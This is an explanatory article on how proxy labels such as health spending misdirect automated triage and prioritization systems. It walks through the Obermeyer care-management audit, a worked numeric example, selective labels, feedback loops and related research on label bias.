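# Proxy Labels in Automated Prioritization: How Triage Systems Misdirect Care

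## What a prioritization system predicts

A prioritization system is software that ranks or sorts cases so that limited attention goes to some before others. Hospitals use such software to pick patients for extra nursing, child welfare agencies to decide which reports to investigate, housing programs to order their waiting lists, and service desks to sort incoming tickets. Most of these systems use an organization's existing records about a person to predict some future or hidden fact about them, and the people with the highest estimates go first. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) looked at such systems in courts, hospitals, schools and social services. They write that developers mostly benchmark the systems on predictive accuracy, and that no mechanism holds anyone to account for whether people end up better off. What the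 software predicts therefore matters a great deal, and it is often not quite what the organization cares about.

### A queue with more patients than places

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs for patients with complicated illnesses. Dedicated nurses coordinate the patients' treatment, and primary care clinics keep extra appointment slots open for them. These programs are expensive, so they have far fewer places than there are sick people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes how one large academic hospital filled its program. During each enrollment period, a commercial product gave every patient a score. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically listed for enrollment. Those between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their primary care doctor, who received some background data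 and considered whether the program would help. In a system with 50,000 patients, 1,500 would be listed automatically, 21,000 would be referred to their doctors, and the score would trigger nothing for the other 27,500.

To build such a list, the hospital starts with a *target*, the quantity it wants to act on, in this case a patient's medical need over the coming year. Its database has no column for that need, so the developer picks a *label*, a recorded outcome for the model to predict. Here the label was the cost of the patient's care. A label that stands in for a target it does not fully match is a *proxy label*.

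The developer then collects past records in which the label is already known. One year of a patient's insurance claims supplies the *features*, which are the model's inputs, and the following year's costs are the label. Training adjusts a formula until its output, computed from the first year's features, is as close as possible to the second year's costs across thousands of patients. The hospital then runs the formula on its current patients, whose costs for the coming year are not yet known. The output is the *risk score*. Staff sort patients by score and set a *threshold*, the score above which a patient gets the extra attention, and nurses start calling the patients above it.

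Let *X* be a patient's claims last year, *C* the cost of their care this year, and *H* their health needs this year. The program is meant to rank patients by E[*H* | *X*], their expected need given those claims, but the software ranks them by E[*C* | *X*], their expected cost given the same claims. The two rankings agree only to the extent that cost follows need.

A score is *calibrated* across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. For a score *R*, an outcome *Y* and two groups *a* and *b*, this means that E[*Y* | *R*, *a*] = E[*Y* | *R*, *b*]. Whether a score is calibrated therefore depends on which outcome is chosen as *Y*. A score can be well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for health, and Obermeyer and colleagues found a large gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score.

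The hospital also made an assumption unrelated to the label, that the patients with the greatest needs would gain most from the program. *Benefit* is how much better a person does with the help than without it, and it can differ from need. A gravely ill patient may gain little from a coordinating nurse, while a moderately ill one may avoid a hospital stay with the same help. Estimating benefit requires estimating the program's causal effect on each patient. Assuming that benefit rises with need turns the task into pure prediction, which is much easier, and the same shortcut is common well beyond medicine.

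### From a goal to a column of data

This early stage is usually called problem formulation, which *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines as translating a real-world problem into a prediction task. Outsiders rarely observe it. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas had six months of fieldwork inside a large American e-commerce and media company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. They followed a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. CarCorp's managers hoped to "improve the quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

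The staff had no agreed definition of lead quality, so they settled on a practical one, in which a good lead was a person whom that particular dealer would finance. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists could not train on approvals. They used credit scores instead, though the company had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. People in the market believed that a score over 500 made approval far more likely, so the project tried to predict which leads scored above 500. The best models did slightly better than a coin flip, partly because so many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, which spans the cutoff, and the company halted the work.

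Passi and Barocas focus on a "chain of proxies" in which credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, the dealer's decision for whether a lead was financeable, and financeability for lead quality. Each link was reasonable given the data at hand, and nobody set out to swap one goal for another. The project failed because credit scores were hard to predict. If they had been easy to predict, CarCorp would presumably have shipped a model that predicted credit scores and called its output lead quality.

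The literature has no settled terms for the outcome a decision-maker wants and the recorded variable that stands in for it. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a law review article on employment discrimination, popularized "target variable" for the outcome a model is built to find, so many later papers use "target" to mean the label. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses *Y*\* for what the decision-maker wants and *Y* for the observed stand-in. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a manual for organizations checking their own software, uses "ideal target" and "actual target". The clearest usage is probably in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026), which keeps "target" for the thing itself, such as disease or need, and warns against confusing it with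 the variable that represents it in the data.

### Why organizations pick the labels they pick

Health datasets contain no variable called "future health needs", as the playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues points out, just as lenders' files contain income but not creditworthiness and court files contain arrests but not criminality. A prioritization system therefore has to predict a substitute, usually something the organization already records.

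Spending is the obvious proxy for need in health care. Insurers require a claim before they pay, so a dollar figure already exists for each insured patient. Measuring need directly would take diagnoses, laboratory results and perhaps an examination, which some patients have not had. Repeat contact is similarly convenient for a hotline or a city service because staff routinely log every call. Past staff decisions are also easy to obtain, since each closed case includes one. When people ask for help in writing, urgent wording is available before anyone investigates the problem.

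These labels are plausible as well as convenient. Sick people do run up medical bills, and a family in danger may well be the subject of several reports. But each label also records something besides need. Spending depends on who can get an appointment, repeat contact on who calls, and a label made from wording on who writes forcefully. Staff decisions reflect the habits of the staff. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes an early example. In the 1980s, a British medical school with too many applicants built a program to sort them, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The earlier selectors had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their preferences.

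Some error in a label is tolerable. If a billing office made random mistakes in both directions, unrelated to the patient, they would tend to cancel out over a large dataset. The harm comes from *label bias*, which is systematic error in the label as a measure of the target that is larger for some groups than for others. If one group of patients gets less treatment for the same illness, more data of the same kind will not correct the error, because the new records will have the same shortfall.

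### Proxy labels and proxy features

A proxy label is easy to confuse with a *proxy feature*, a term used in debates about discrimination for an input that stands in for something like race or income. Home address is the standard example, because in a segregated city it reveals a good deal about both.

Commuting provides an example of both a proxy feature and a proxy label. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), prepared with Selbst for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes Evolv, a firm that sold employers a tool for predicting which workers would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It also knew that this proxy feature could track race, given where people live, so it removed distance from the model. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the hypothetical example of an employer who defines a good employee as one who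 is rarely late, which makes lateness a proxy label. Poorer workers who live far from the city center would be late more often because of traffic and missed connections, even if they outperformed their colleagues at everything else. If the employer deleted the distance column, the model would still predict punctuality from the remaining columns.

A model that uses a proxy feature may accurately predict something that matters. Barocas and Selbst place such models among those that are "too good", where the objection is to who loses out when an employer acts on the prediction. Removing or restricting the feature is a coherent response, though other columns in the data often carry much of the same information. A model trained on a proxy label, by contrast, predicts the wrong thing, and the remedy is to train it on something closer to the target.

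A system can also estimate the right quantity but do so less accurately for some groups, which can look from the outside like predicting the wrong quantity. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from the light that passes through the skin, perform worse on Black patients, probably because their makers calibrated them mainly on white patients. Because blood oxygen is the right quantity to estimate, Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook recommends more representative data. They report that wrong labels were far more common than this problem in their work with dozens of organizations.

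The choice of inputs affects how much a poor label misdirects care. Developers often give a model every column they have, assuming that useless ones will do no harm. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) tested this practice on a synthetic copy of the hospital data behind the care management study. It compared two models trained to predict future medical costs. One used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and it also selected more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending, partly because it carries information about access to care that has little to do with illness. A developer who must use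 a poor label can therefore limit the harm by leaving out inputs when there is reason to think they track the label more closely than they track need.

### Why routine accuracy checks miss the error

Before a model goes into use, its developer normally runs it on past records held back from training and compares its predictions with the labels in those records. This test catches many faults, but it cannot detect a label that measures the wrong thing, because it uses the label as the correct answer.

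A patient with poorly controlled diabetes who lives far from the nearest clinic and seldom gets an appointment may have small medical bills. If the model predicts small bills for her the next year and they are small, the test counts the prediction as a success, even though she is just the sort of person the program exists to find. Passi and Barocas argue more generally that when the same process has mislabeled both the training data and the test data, no one can tell from those data when the model is wrong. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes this problem to the prevailing "label-matching" idea of accuracy in machine learning, under which a prediction is right if it agrees with the dataset.

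Breaking the results down by race does not help if the predictions are still checked against the same label. The cost model in the care management case predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients, but the playbook says "it predicted a biased target very well". Adebamowo and colleagues argue that adjusting the scores later to make them fairer between groups cannot fix the choice of label either, because the adjusted score still measures cost and the program needs a measure of illness.

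Even the people in charge may not know which label they are relying on. The playbook describes an imagined but recognizable conversation in which an analyst asks a hospital's team lead what their "risk engine" predicts, and the lead answers that it predicts risk. It actually predicts total medical expenditure over the next year, which is stated only in the vendor's promotional material.

Ordinary operations often fail to expose the mistake, because the people whom the system passes over leave no record of having been passed over. A manager can read the program's notes on its enrollees and find patients who did not need the place, but those notes do not cover the diabetic patient. No dataset shows how she would have fared with a nurse's help either, since, as Guerdan and colleagues stress, data contain the outcome only for the action that someone took. The gap is wider in some settings, such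 as lending, where a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which outcomes are recorded only for the people whom an earlier decision let through. The problem is harder to notice in medical records, where a patient whom no doctor tested can be labeled as not having the disease.

Using the system can produce evidence in its favor. Guerdan and colleagues note that enrolling a patient in a treatment program may raise medical costs while improving the patient's health. A developer who retrains the system on the following year's claims would then find that the selected patients were expensive, as predicted. Some of the system's misses do show up in the claims, for instance when an untreated illness leads to an emergency admission and a large bill. Misses are least likely to show up when patients stay away from care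 altogether.

To find the error, someone has to state what the scores are meant to predict and compare them with a separate measure of it. The academic hospital could supply such a measure because it held diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs alongside the insurance claims. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had no equivalent when they studied criminal risk scores. They had rearrest data on nearly 26,000 people but no record of crimes that never led to an arrest, so they had to simulate offending under a range of assumptions about how it varied between neighborhoods.

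## Theory: how a mismatched label changes who is chosen

Real datasets seldom record the target, so it is hard to tell exactly who lost a place because of a proxy label. An invented population, in which every person's illnesses and bills are known, makes it possible to count these people.

### A worked example

A care program has 170 places intended for the people with the largest number of chronic illnesses, who may not be the people who would benefit most. Group A has 40 people with five illnesses, 80 with four and 120 with three. Its members can see doctors easily, and each illness costs $2,000 a year to treat. Group B has 20 people with five illnesses and 30 with four. Its members get less treatment for the same conditions, so each illness costs $1,400 a year.

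If the program ranks people by number of illnesses, it admits all 60 people with five illnesses and all 110 with four, which fills its 170 places. Group A gets 120 places and group B gets 50.

Now suppose the program ranks people by next year's spending, using a model that predicts every bill to the dollar.

| Group and illnesses | People | Spending each | Admitted by illness | Admitted by spending |
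|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, five | 40 | $10,000 | 40 | 40 |
| A, four | 80 | $8,000 | 80 | 80 |
| B, five | 20 | $7,000 | 20 | 20 |
| A, three | 120 | $6,000 | 0 | 30 |
| B, four | 30 | $5,600 | 30 | 0 |

The people in the top three rows take 140 places. The 120 members of group A with three illnesses are the next most expensive, and 30 of them get the remaining places by lot. Group A now has 150 places and group B has 20. Thirty people with four illnesses have lost their places to 30 people with three.

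Within each group, sicker patients always have higher spending, so the ranking is still perfect. An auditor who examined the groups separately would find nothing wrong, because the mistake appears only when the program merges them into one queue.

The damage also depends on where the threshold falls. If group B's spending had exceeded $1,500 per illness, its members with four illnesses would have cost more than $6,000 and kept their places, so a spending shortfall of less than 25% would not have changed who was chosen. If it had been below $1,200 per illness, even group B's members with five illnesses would have ranked behind group A's members with three, and group B would have had no places.

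### Calibration on the label and on the target

Let *R* be the score (predicted spending), *C* the actual spending and *H* the number of illnesses. The score is calibrated for spending if, at every score *r*,

E[*C* | *R* = *r*, A] = E[*C* | *R* = *r*, B].

The model passes, since its predictions are exact and both sides equal *r*. Calibration for illness would require

E[*H* | *R* = *r*, A] = E[*H* | *R* = *r*, B].

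Here the left side is *r*/2,000 and the right side is *r*/1,400, so the model fails. At any score, a member of group B has about 43% more illnesses than a member of group A.

No single score in the table occurs in both groups, so an analyst would have to compare people within a band of scores, such as $5,500 to $7,500. That band includes 120 people from group A, whose predicted and actual spending both average $6,000, and all 50 people from group B, whose predicted and actual spending both average $6,160. Although the groups' average scores are nearly equal, the people from group A have an average of 3 illnesses, while those from group B have 4.4.

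Improving calibration on a biased label can worsen calibration on the target. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) showed this in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, using the synthetic copy of the hospital data behind the care management study. They first trained a model to predict spending without using race. At the same score, white patients had higher spending and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race as an input closed the spending gap at the 55th percentile, the cutoff for referral to a doctor, but widened the gap in chronic conditions. Anyone who checked only spending would have concluded that the second model was fairer.

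A second measure of the target can reveal the problem more reliably than it can rule it out. Suppose the second measure depends on the target and has no separate connection to group membership. If groups with the same score differ on that measure, they must also differ on the target. If they do not, the target may still be unequal, because noise in the second measure can hide a gap. In simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues, the noisier of two unbiased measures showed the smaller gap. The test also requires knowing that the second measure is unbiased, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to recognize a biased label when no such measure exists.

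### Random noise and label bias

Some label errors do not change the ranking. If the label *L* equals the target *T* plus random noise *e*, and *e* averages zero and is unrelated to *T* or the features *X*, then E[*L* | *X*] = E[*T* | *X*]. A model with enough data therefore learns the same ranking from the noisy label as it would from the target.

With label bias, *L* = *T* + *b*(*G*) + *e*, where *b* depends on the person's group *G*. The average error is no longer zero within each group. In the worked example, group B's bills are $600 too low for every illness.

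Yes-or-no labels follow the same logic. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, use a model with two error rates. The false positive rate α is how often the label is "yes" when the truth is "no", and the false negative rate β is how often the label is "no" when the truth is "yes". The chance of a recorded "yes" is then

P(*L* = 1 | *X*) = α + (1 − α − β) · P(*T* = 1 | *X*).

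If α and β are the same for everyone and α + β is less than 1, people with a higher chance of a true "yes" also have a higher chance of a recorded one. The errors move the scores closer together without changing their order. If α or β differs between two groups, people with the same need get different scores depending on their group.

### When an added feature makes the choice worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out when an extra input makes a model trained on a proxy label worse at predicting the target. Their Theorem 1 compares two predictors of the label. The simple one uses the features *X*, so its prediction is *p* = E[*L* | *X*]. The fuller one also uses an extra feature or set of features *Z*, so its prediction is *q* = E[*L* | *X*, *Z*]. The theorem gives the difference between their mean squared errors on the target:

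E[(*q* − *T*)²] − E[(*p* − *T*)²] = E[Var(*L* | *X*)] − E[Var(*L* | *X*, *Z*)] − 2E[Cov(*q*, *T* | *X*)].

A positive result means that adding *Z* made the predictions of the target worse. On the right-hand side of the equation, the two variance terms together give the improvement in predicting the label, which is never negative and equals the average squared change in the predictions when *Z* is added. The covariance term depends on whether the predictions move in the right direction, and it is large and positive if, among people with the same *X*, those whose scores rise have more of the target.

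If that covariance is zero or negative, the fuller model does worse on the target, unless the two models make identical predictions. Its error on the target rises by at least as much as its error on the label falls. A feature that looks more useful in an ordinary accuracy test can therefore do more damage. When the label is the target itself, or the target plus independent random noise, the covariance equals the improvement in predicting the label. The right side is then negative, and the usual advice to include every feature is sound.

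The worked example fits the theorem. If a developer trains a spending model that uses only the number of illnesses each person has, it predicts $9,000 for five illnesses, about $7,345 for four and $6,000 for three. These predictions are wrong for everyone with more than three illnesses, but they rank people in the right order, so the program admits the right 170 people. If the developer adds group membership, every spending prediction becomes exact, but 30 people with four illnesses lose their places. Illness does not vary among people with the same number of illnesses, so the covariance is zero and predicting spending more accurately only does harm.

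Calculating the covariance requires data on the target, which a developer usually lacks. Corollary 1 in the paper by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues gives a condition that is easier to reason about. Let *Z* be a single feature, and suppose the fuller prediction is linear in it, so that *q* = *f*(*X*) + *cZ*. If the two predictors differ, and either

E[Cov(*T*, *Z* | *X*)] = 0 or sign(E[Cov(*T*, *Z* | *X*)]) = −sign(E[Cov(*L*, *Z* | *X*)]),

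then E[(*p* − *T*)²] < E[(*q* − *T*)²], and the simple model is better. In words, compare people who are alike on everything else in the model. If those with a higher *Z* have more of the label but no more of the target, or less of it, the developer should leave *Z* out.

A feature can fail this condition and still do harm. With the same linear form, Theorem 1 implies that a feature positively related to both the target and the label does harm whenever its covariance with the target is less than half its covariance with the label. The developer can calculate the covariance with the label from the data, but judging the covariance with the target requires knowing how the records were produced.

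The paper's main example is policing. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. Fewer offenses lead to the same number of arrests there, so that person has probably offended less. If the neighborhood has little effect on behavior, that person is also likely to offend less in the future, yet is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighborhood as an input will raise this person's score when it should lower it. In a synthetic version of this example, the model with neighborhood always predicted arrests better, but the model without it predicted behavior better when the link between neighborhood and behavior was weak.

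The researchers then used 25,918 felony cases from one large American county, dating from 2013 to 2019. Their fuller model used a person's age, number of past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a high-policing district, and their simple model left out the district. Both learned from real rearrests. To simulate true offending, the researchers gave each person a probability of reoffending equal to

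logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρ · district).

The function logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability, and "district" is 1 for a high-policing area and 0 elsewhere. The value ρ is the assumed link between district and offending among people of the same age and arrest record. The simple model identified future offenders better when ρ was negative, and the fuller model did so when ρ was sufficiently positive. The true value of ρ in that county cannot be determined from the simulation, so the decision to include district rests on a factual belief about crime and policing that a developer may never have examined.

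The researchers compared cost models with 128 and 150 inputs. They did not need to simulate a target, because the synthetic hospital data include later illness as well as cost. The smaller model, which left out past spending and demographics (age, sex and race), found more high-need patients. Because the researchers removed both sets of inputs together, the comparison does not show which removal helped more. They also defined high need as having at least three chronic diseases, which is only an approximation.

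### Other ways a label can fail

In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) pointed out that health data contain errors in the inputs as well as the outcomes. An algorithm trained on these data can reproduce the health system's existing mistakes and even magnify them. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), they argued that bias from a mismeasured label is distinct from other kinds of algorithmic bias and harder to detect.

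Guerdan and colleagues distinguish five problems with proxy labels. One of them, *outcome measurement error*, is the mismatch between label and target in the worked example, and it can affect any prediction task. The other four arise only when the decision the software informs can also change the outcome.

*Intervention effects* occur when past help has altered the outcomes in the training data. Suppose a school tutored its weakest students and many of them passed. A model trained on those results may rate similar students as likely to pass, and the school may then withhold the tutoring that helped the earlier students. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary prediction underestimates risk for those high-risk people who respond best to help.

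*Selective labels* affect child welfare agencies as well as banks, since an agency may learn about some outcomes only for the reports it accepted for investigation. *Selection bias* occurs when earlier decision-makers treated some kinds of people differently, leaving them over- or underrepresented among the recorded outcomes. Models that predict rearrest, for example, have performed worse for groups to whom judges had historically denied bail. *Confounding* occurs when decision-makers acted on information that is relevant to the outcome but missing from the data, such as something a caller told a social worker by phone. Statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for this missing information.

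An organization can fix one of these problems and still have the others. If the program in the worked example switched from spending to diagnoses, it would no longer undercount group B because of that group's smaller bills, but it would still have no diagnosis for a patient whom no doctor had tested.

### How selective testing can reverse a ranking

Missing diagnoses matter more because doctors test the patients they are worried about, who differ from those they do not test. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found that this can reverse a model's ranking. They studied electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that doctors use to look for a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Confirming this problem requires catheterization, an invasive test that only some patients undergo. Some cases are not visible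 on an ECG, but doctors may suspect them from symptoms or blood tests that an ECG model never receives.

In an invented example, 5% of patients have hidden disease, whatever their ECG looks like. Among 1,000 patients with a normal-looking ECG, that is 50 people. Doctors test 40 of them because of their symptoms, along with about 48 of the 950 without hidden disease. Hidden disease is then present in 46% of the tested patients and only 1% of the untested ones. When the ECG looks abnormal, doctors test almost everyone, say 95% of patients with hidden disease and 90% of the rest, so the rate of hidden disease among those tested stays near 5%.

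The visible disease affects 2% of patients with normal ECGs and 30% of those with abnormal ones. When it is included, the total risk among tested patients is about 48% with a normal ECG and 35% with an abnormal one. Among untested patients, it is about 3% and 33%. A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would therefore rank untested patients with normal ECGs above those with abnormal ones, even though their risk is much lower.

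More generally, suppose doctors test a share *a* of patients with hidden disease and a share *b* of patients without it. Selection multiplies the odds of hidden disease by *a*/*b* among the tested and by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) among the untested. The bigger the gap between *a* and *b* for patients with normal-looking ECGs, the more misleading it is to generalize from those who were tested.

The researchers looked for this pattern in emergency department records. They trained three existing ECG models on catheterized patients, using a stent or bypass operation within ten days as the label. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so chance is 0.5. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterized patients. Among untested patients, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than chance,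 at predicting a major cardiovascular event within 30 days.

Those two sets of scores use different outcomes, because nobody knows which untested patients needed a stent. Some cardiovascular events also have causes other than a missed diagnosis. But a further experiment makes the explanation more convincing. The researchers trained models on a Chinese dataset in which all 18,909 patients had undergone the invasive test, then applied them to the untested emergency patients. Models trained on types of heart attack that are visible on an ECG scored between 0.680 and 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without any change on the ECG, scored 0.310. Every model was tested on the same untested patients and outcomes, so the choice of label made the difference. A label can be a correct diagnosis and still produce a harmful ranking if the condition doesn't show up in the model's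 inputs.

### When attention creates the records

The problem can grow when the model's output determines whose outcomes the organization will see. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example that translates easily into lending. Suppose 90% of applicants are of a common type and 10% are of a rare type, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which cannot be negative. It gives rare applicants a score of θ and common applicants a score of −θ, and the bank lends to anyone who scores zero or above.

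If the bank could see everyone's outcome, retraining would set θ to zero and everybody would get a loan. But if θ starts slightly above zero, only the rare applicants get loans, and they all repay. When the bank retrains on those repayments, θ rises to the highest value allowed. The bank now has a perfect repayment record while turning away 90% of its creditworthy applicants.

Attention can also add to the records of the people who receive it. In the worked example, the members of group B with four illnesses started with annual spending $400 below that of the 30 members of group A who had three illnesses and were enrolled. If enrollment adds $500 to a person's annual spending without changing their illnesses, the gap is $900 a year later.

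Suppose group B then gains better access to doctors and its spending rises to $1,550 per illness. Its members with four illnesses now cost $6,200 each, which would have been enough for a place in the first year. It is no longer enough, because the 30 people already enrolled cost $6,500 each.

The hospital data contain some evidence of such an effect. In their paper on measurement error, Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often high cost was wrong as a label for medical need. For patients outside the care program, the false positive rate was 0.37 and the false negative rate was 0.39. For enrolled patients, the rates were 0.64 and 0.13. Under the formula given earlier, a patient with a 50% chance of high need would have a 49% chance of a high-cost label outside the program and about a 75% chance inside it. The researchers consider this consistent with closer supervision leading to higher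 costs. But the hospital had chosen patients partly for their high predicted costs, so some of the gap would probably have appeared even if the program had not raised their costs.

### What missing outcomes still allow

An organization with selective labels can still draw some firm conclusions. Suppose an agency receives 100 reports, investigates 40 and finds harm in 10. Anywhere from none to all of the other 60 cases could involve harm, so the overall rate is between 10% and 70%. That range is wide, but a conclusion that holds for every rate within it does not depend on a guess about the missing cases.

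*Hidden Tails*, one of several 2026 papers that build on this idea, applies it to tail risk, the average loss in the worst cases. The method finds the range of tail risks consistent with the available outcomes. It also ranks options for collecting more data by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost, which could help an organization decide whom to follow up.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask when an organization can be sure that a better decision rule exists, meaning one that is more accurate for both of two groups, with no larger gap in how often it selects members of each. Their method fills in the missing outcomes in the way most favorable to the current rule. It counts a missing outcome as a "yes" if the rule selected the person and a "no" if it did not, so the current rule makes no mistakes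 on these cases. If another rule can still beat the current one under this assumption, they can construct a rule that beats it whatever the missing outcomes really were. If none can, the data do not rule out that the current rule is already on the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

The method needs recorded outcomes of both kinds for every type of person, so it cannot help with a group that an agency has never investigated. Stronger assumptions allow more precise answers. If outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded features, and every type of person has some chance of a recorded outcome, analysts can estimate the trade-off itself. But the first assumption fails when staff act on relevant information that they do not record, as doctors did in the ECG example.

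Valdrighi and colleagues use a cautious form of retraining to limit the feedback loop. Their method uses real outcomes for accepted applicants, while for rejected applicants it takes a range of plausible repayment probabilities and minimizes an upper bound on the error. Under their assumptions, the distance between the resulting model and one trained on complete data is bounded, and this bound tightens when the lender rejects fewer people or can narrow the range of probabilities. In their lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as training with every outcome available.

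In medicine, experts can supply some of the missing information. After a cardiac arrest, treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes using ordinary accuracy measures when the outcome is certain and expert judgments when it is not. Those judgments are imperfect, but they cover patients whom a standard test would leave out.

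Bounds and cautious retraining deal with missing outcomes and generally treat the recorded ones as correct. An agency could use them to estimate how many of the families it never investigated would be reported again, but not how many of their children were in danger.

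## An audit with full access: health spending as a measure of need

People who study commercial software from outside often cannot get its scores, let alone a separate measure of the target. Vendors keep their formulas and training data secret. Researchers can submit test cases and compare the results, which may expose a disparity but seldom explains it. Obermeyer and colleagues went much further in their 2019 audit of care management software because they had the product's inputs, its label, its score for every patient and a record of how healthy each patient turned out to be.

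The hospital gave the researchers this access. It had bought the software from Optum, a subsidiary of the health care company UnitedHealth Group, and let them use the software and the patient data free of charge, according to Undark's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?* (2020). The researchers did not contact Optum until they had finished their analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

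With the scores and the health records, the researchers could check whether patients with the same score were equally ill. Because they knew the label was health spending, they could also check how well the software predicted what its developer had built it to predict. With the inputs, they could train new models on other labels and see which patients would have been chosen instead.

The sample consisted of primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white with no other race or ethnicity. Many appeared in more than one year, so the analysis covers about 100,000 patient-years, 11.9% of them from Black patients. Everyone had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65. The software did not use race as an input.

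### Equal spending, unequal health

At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic listing, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8.

Laboratory results and vital signs, which indicate how severe an illness is, showed the same pattern. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers used earlier trials and long-term studies to calculate that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in mortality and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference.

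Spending, by contrast, was similar for Black and white patients with the same score. At the median score, care for Black patients cost an average of $5,147 in the following year, and care for white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The software therefore predicted its label about equally well for both groups.

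Patients with the same score can have similar spending but different health, because the hospital's Black patients had lower medical costs for the same amount of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. The difference narrowed to $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

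Black patients cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. A manager who saw only the average costs might have concluded that a spending label would favor Black patients.

Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the shortfall. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting transport, time off work and child care. They also point to the relationship between patients and doctors, citing a trial in Oakland in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. The audit does not separate these causes, but any of them would make spending a biased label.

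### Swapping patients and retraining the model

The audit's most widely quoted result comes from a simulation. Starting with everyone above the 97th percentile, the researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No hospital could have run its program this way, because the simulation used the number of conditions each patient actually had that year, whereas a prioritization system has to work from the previous year's claims. The simulation also never moved sick white patients above the threshold. If the hospital had known everyone's illnesses in advance and admitted the sickest people, some of those white patients would have got in, and the Black share would have been lower than 46.5%. That figure shows how unequal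 the two groups' health was near the threshold, but it does not predict what a better label would achieve.

To address that question, the researchers separately trained three models of their own, using the same method and no information about race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the rest. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

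| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The comparison should start from 14.1% rather than 17.7%, because the 17.7% figure is for Optum's product, which was trained on a national dataset. The models differed much less in how well they predicted the various outcomes than in whom they selected, so a developer comparing them on accuracy alone could have justified choosing any of the three.

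Later writers often merge the two experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, credits a change of label with raising the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The mistake is easy to make because the audit's abstract gives those figures as the effect of "remedying this disparity" without describing the swaps. A hospital that changed its label would fall short of 46.5% even if the new label worked as well as it did in the experiment.

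### What the doctors corrected

A high score did not guarantee a place. Doctors reviewed the patients above the 55th percentile, so they could in principle have noticed the sick patients whom the software had ranked too low. The audit compared the 1.3% of the sample who enrolled with several simulated groups of the same size.

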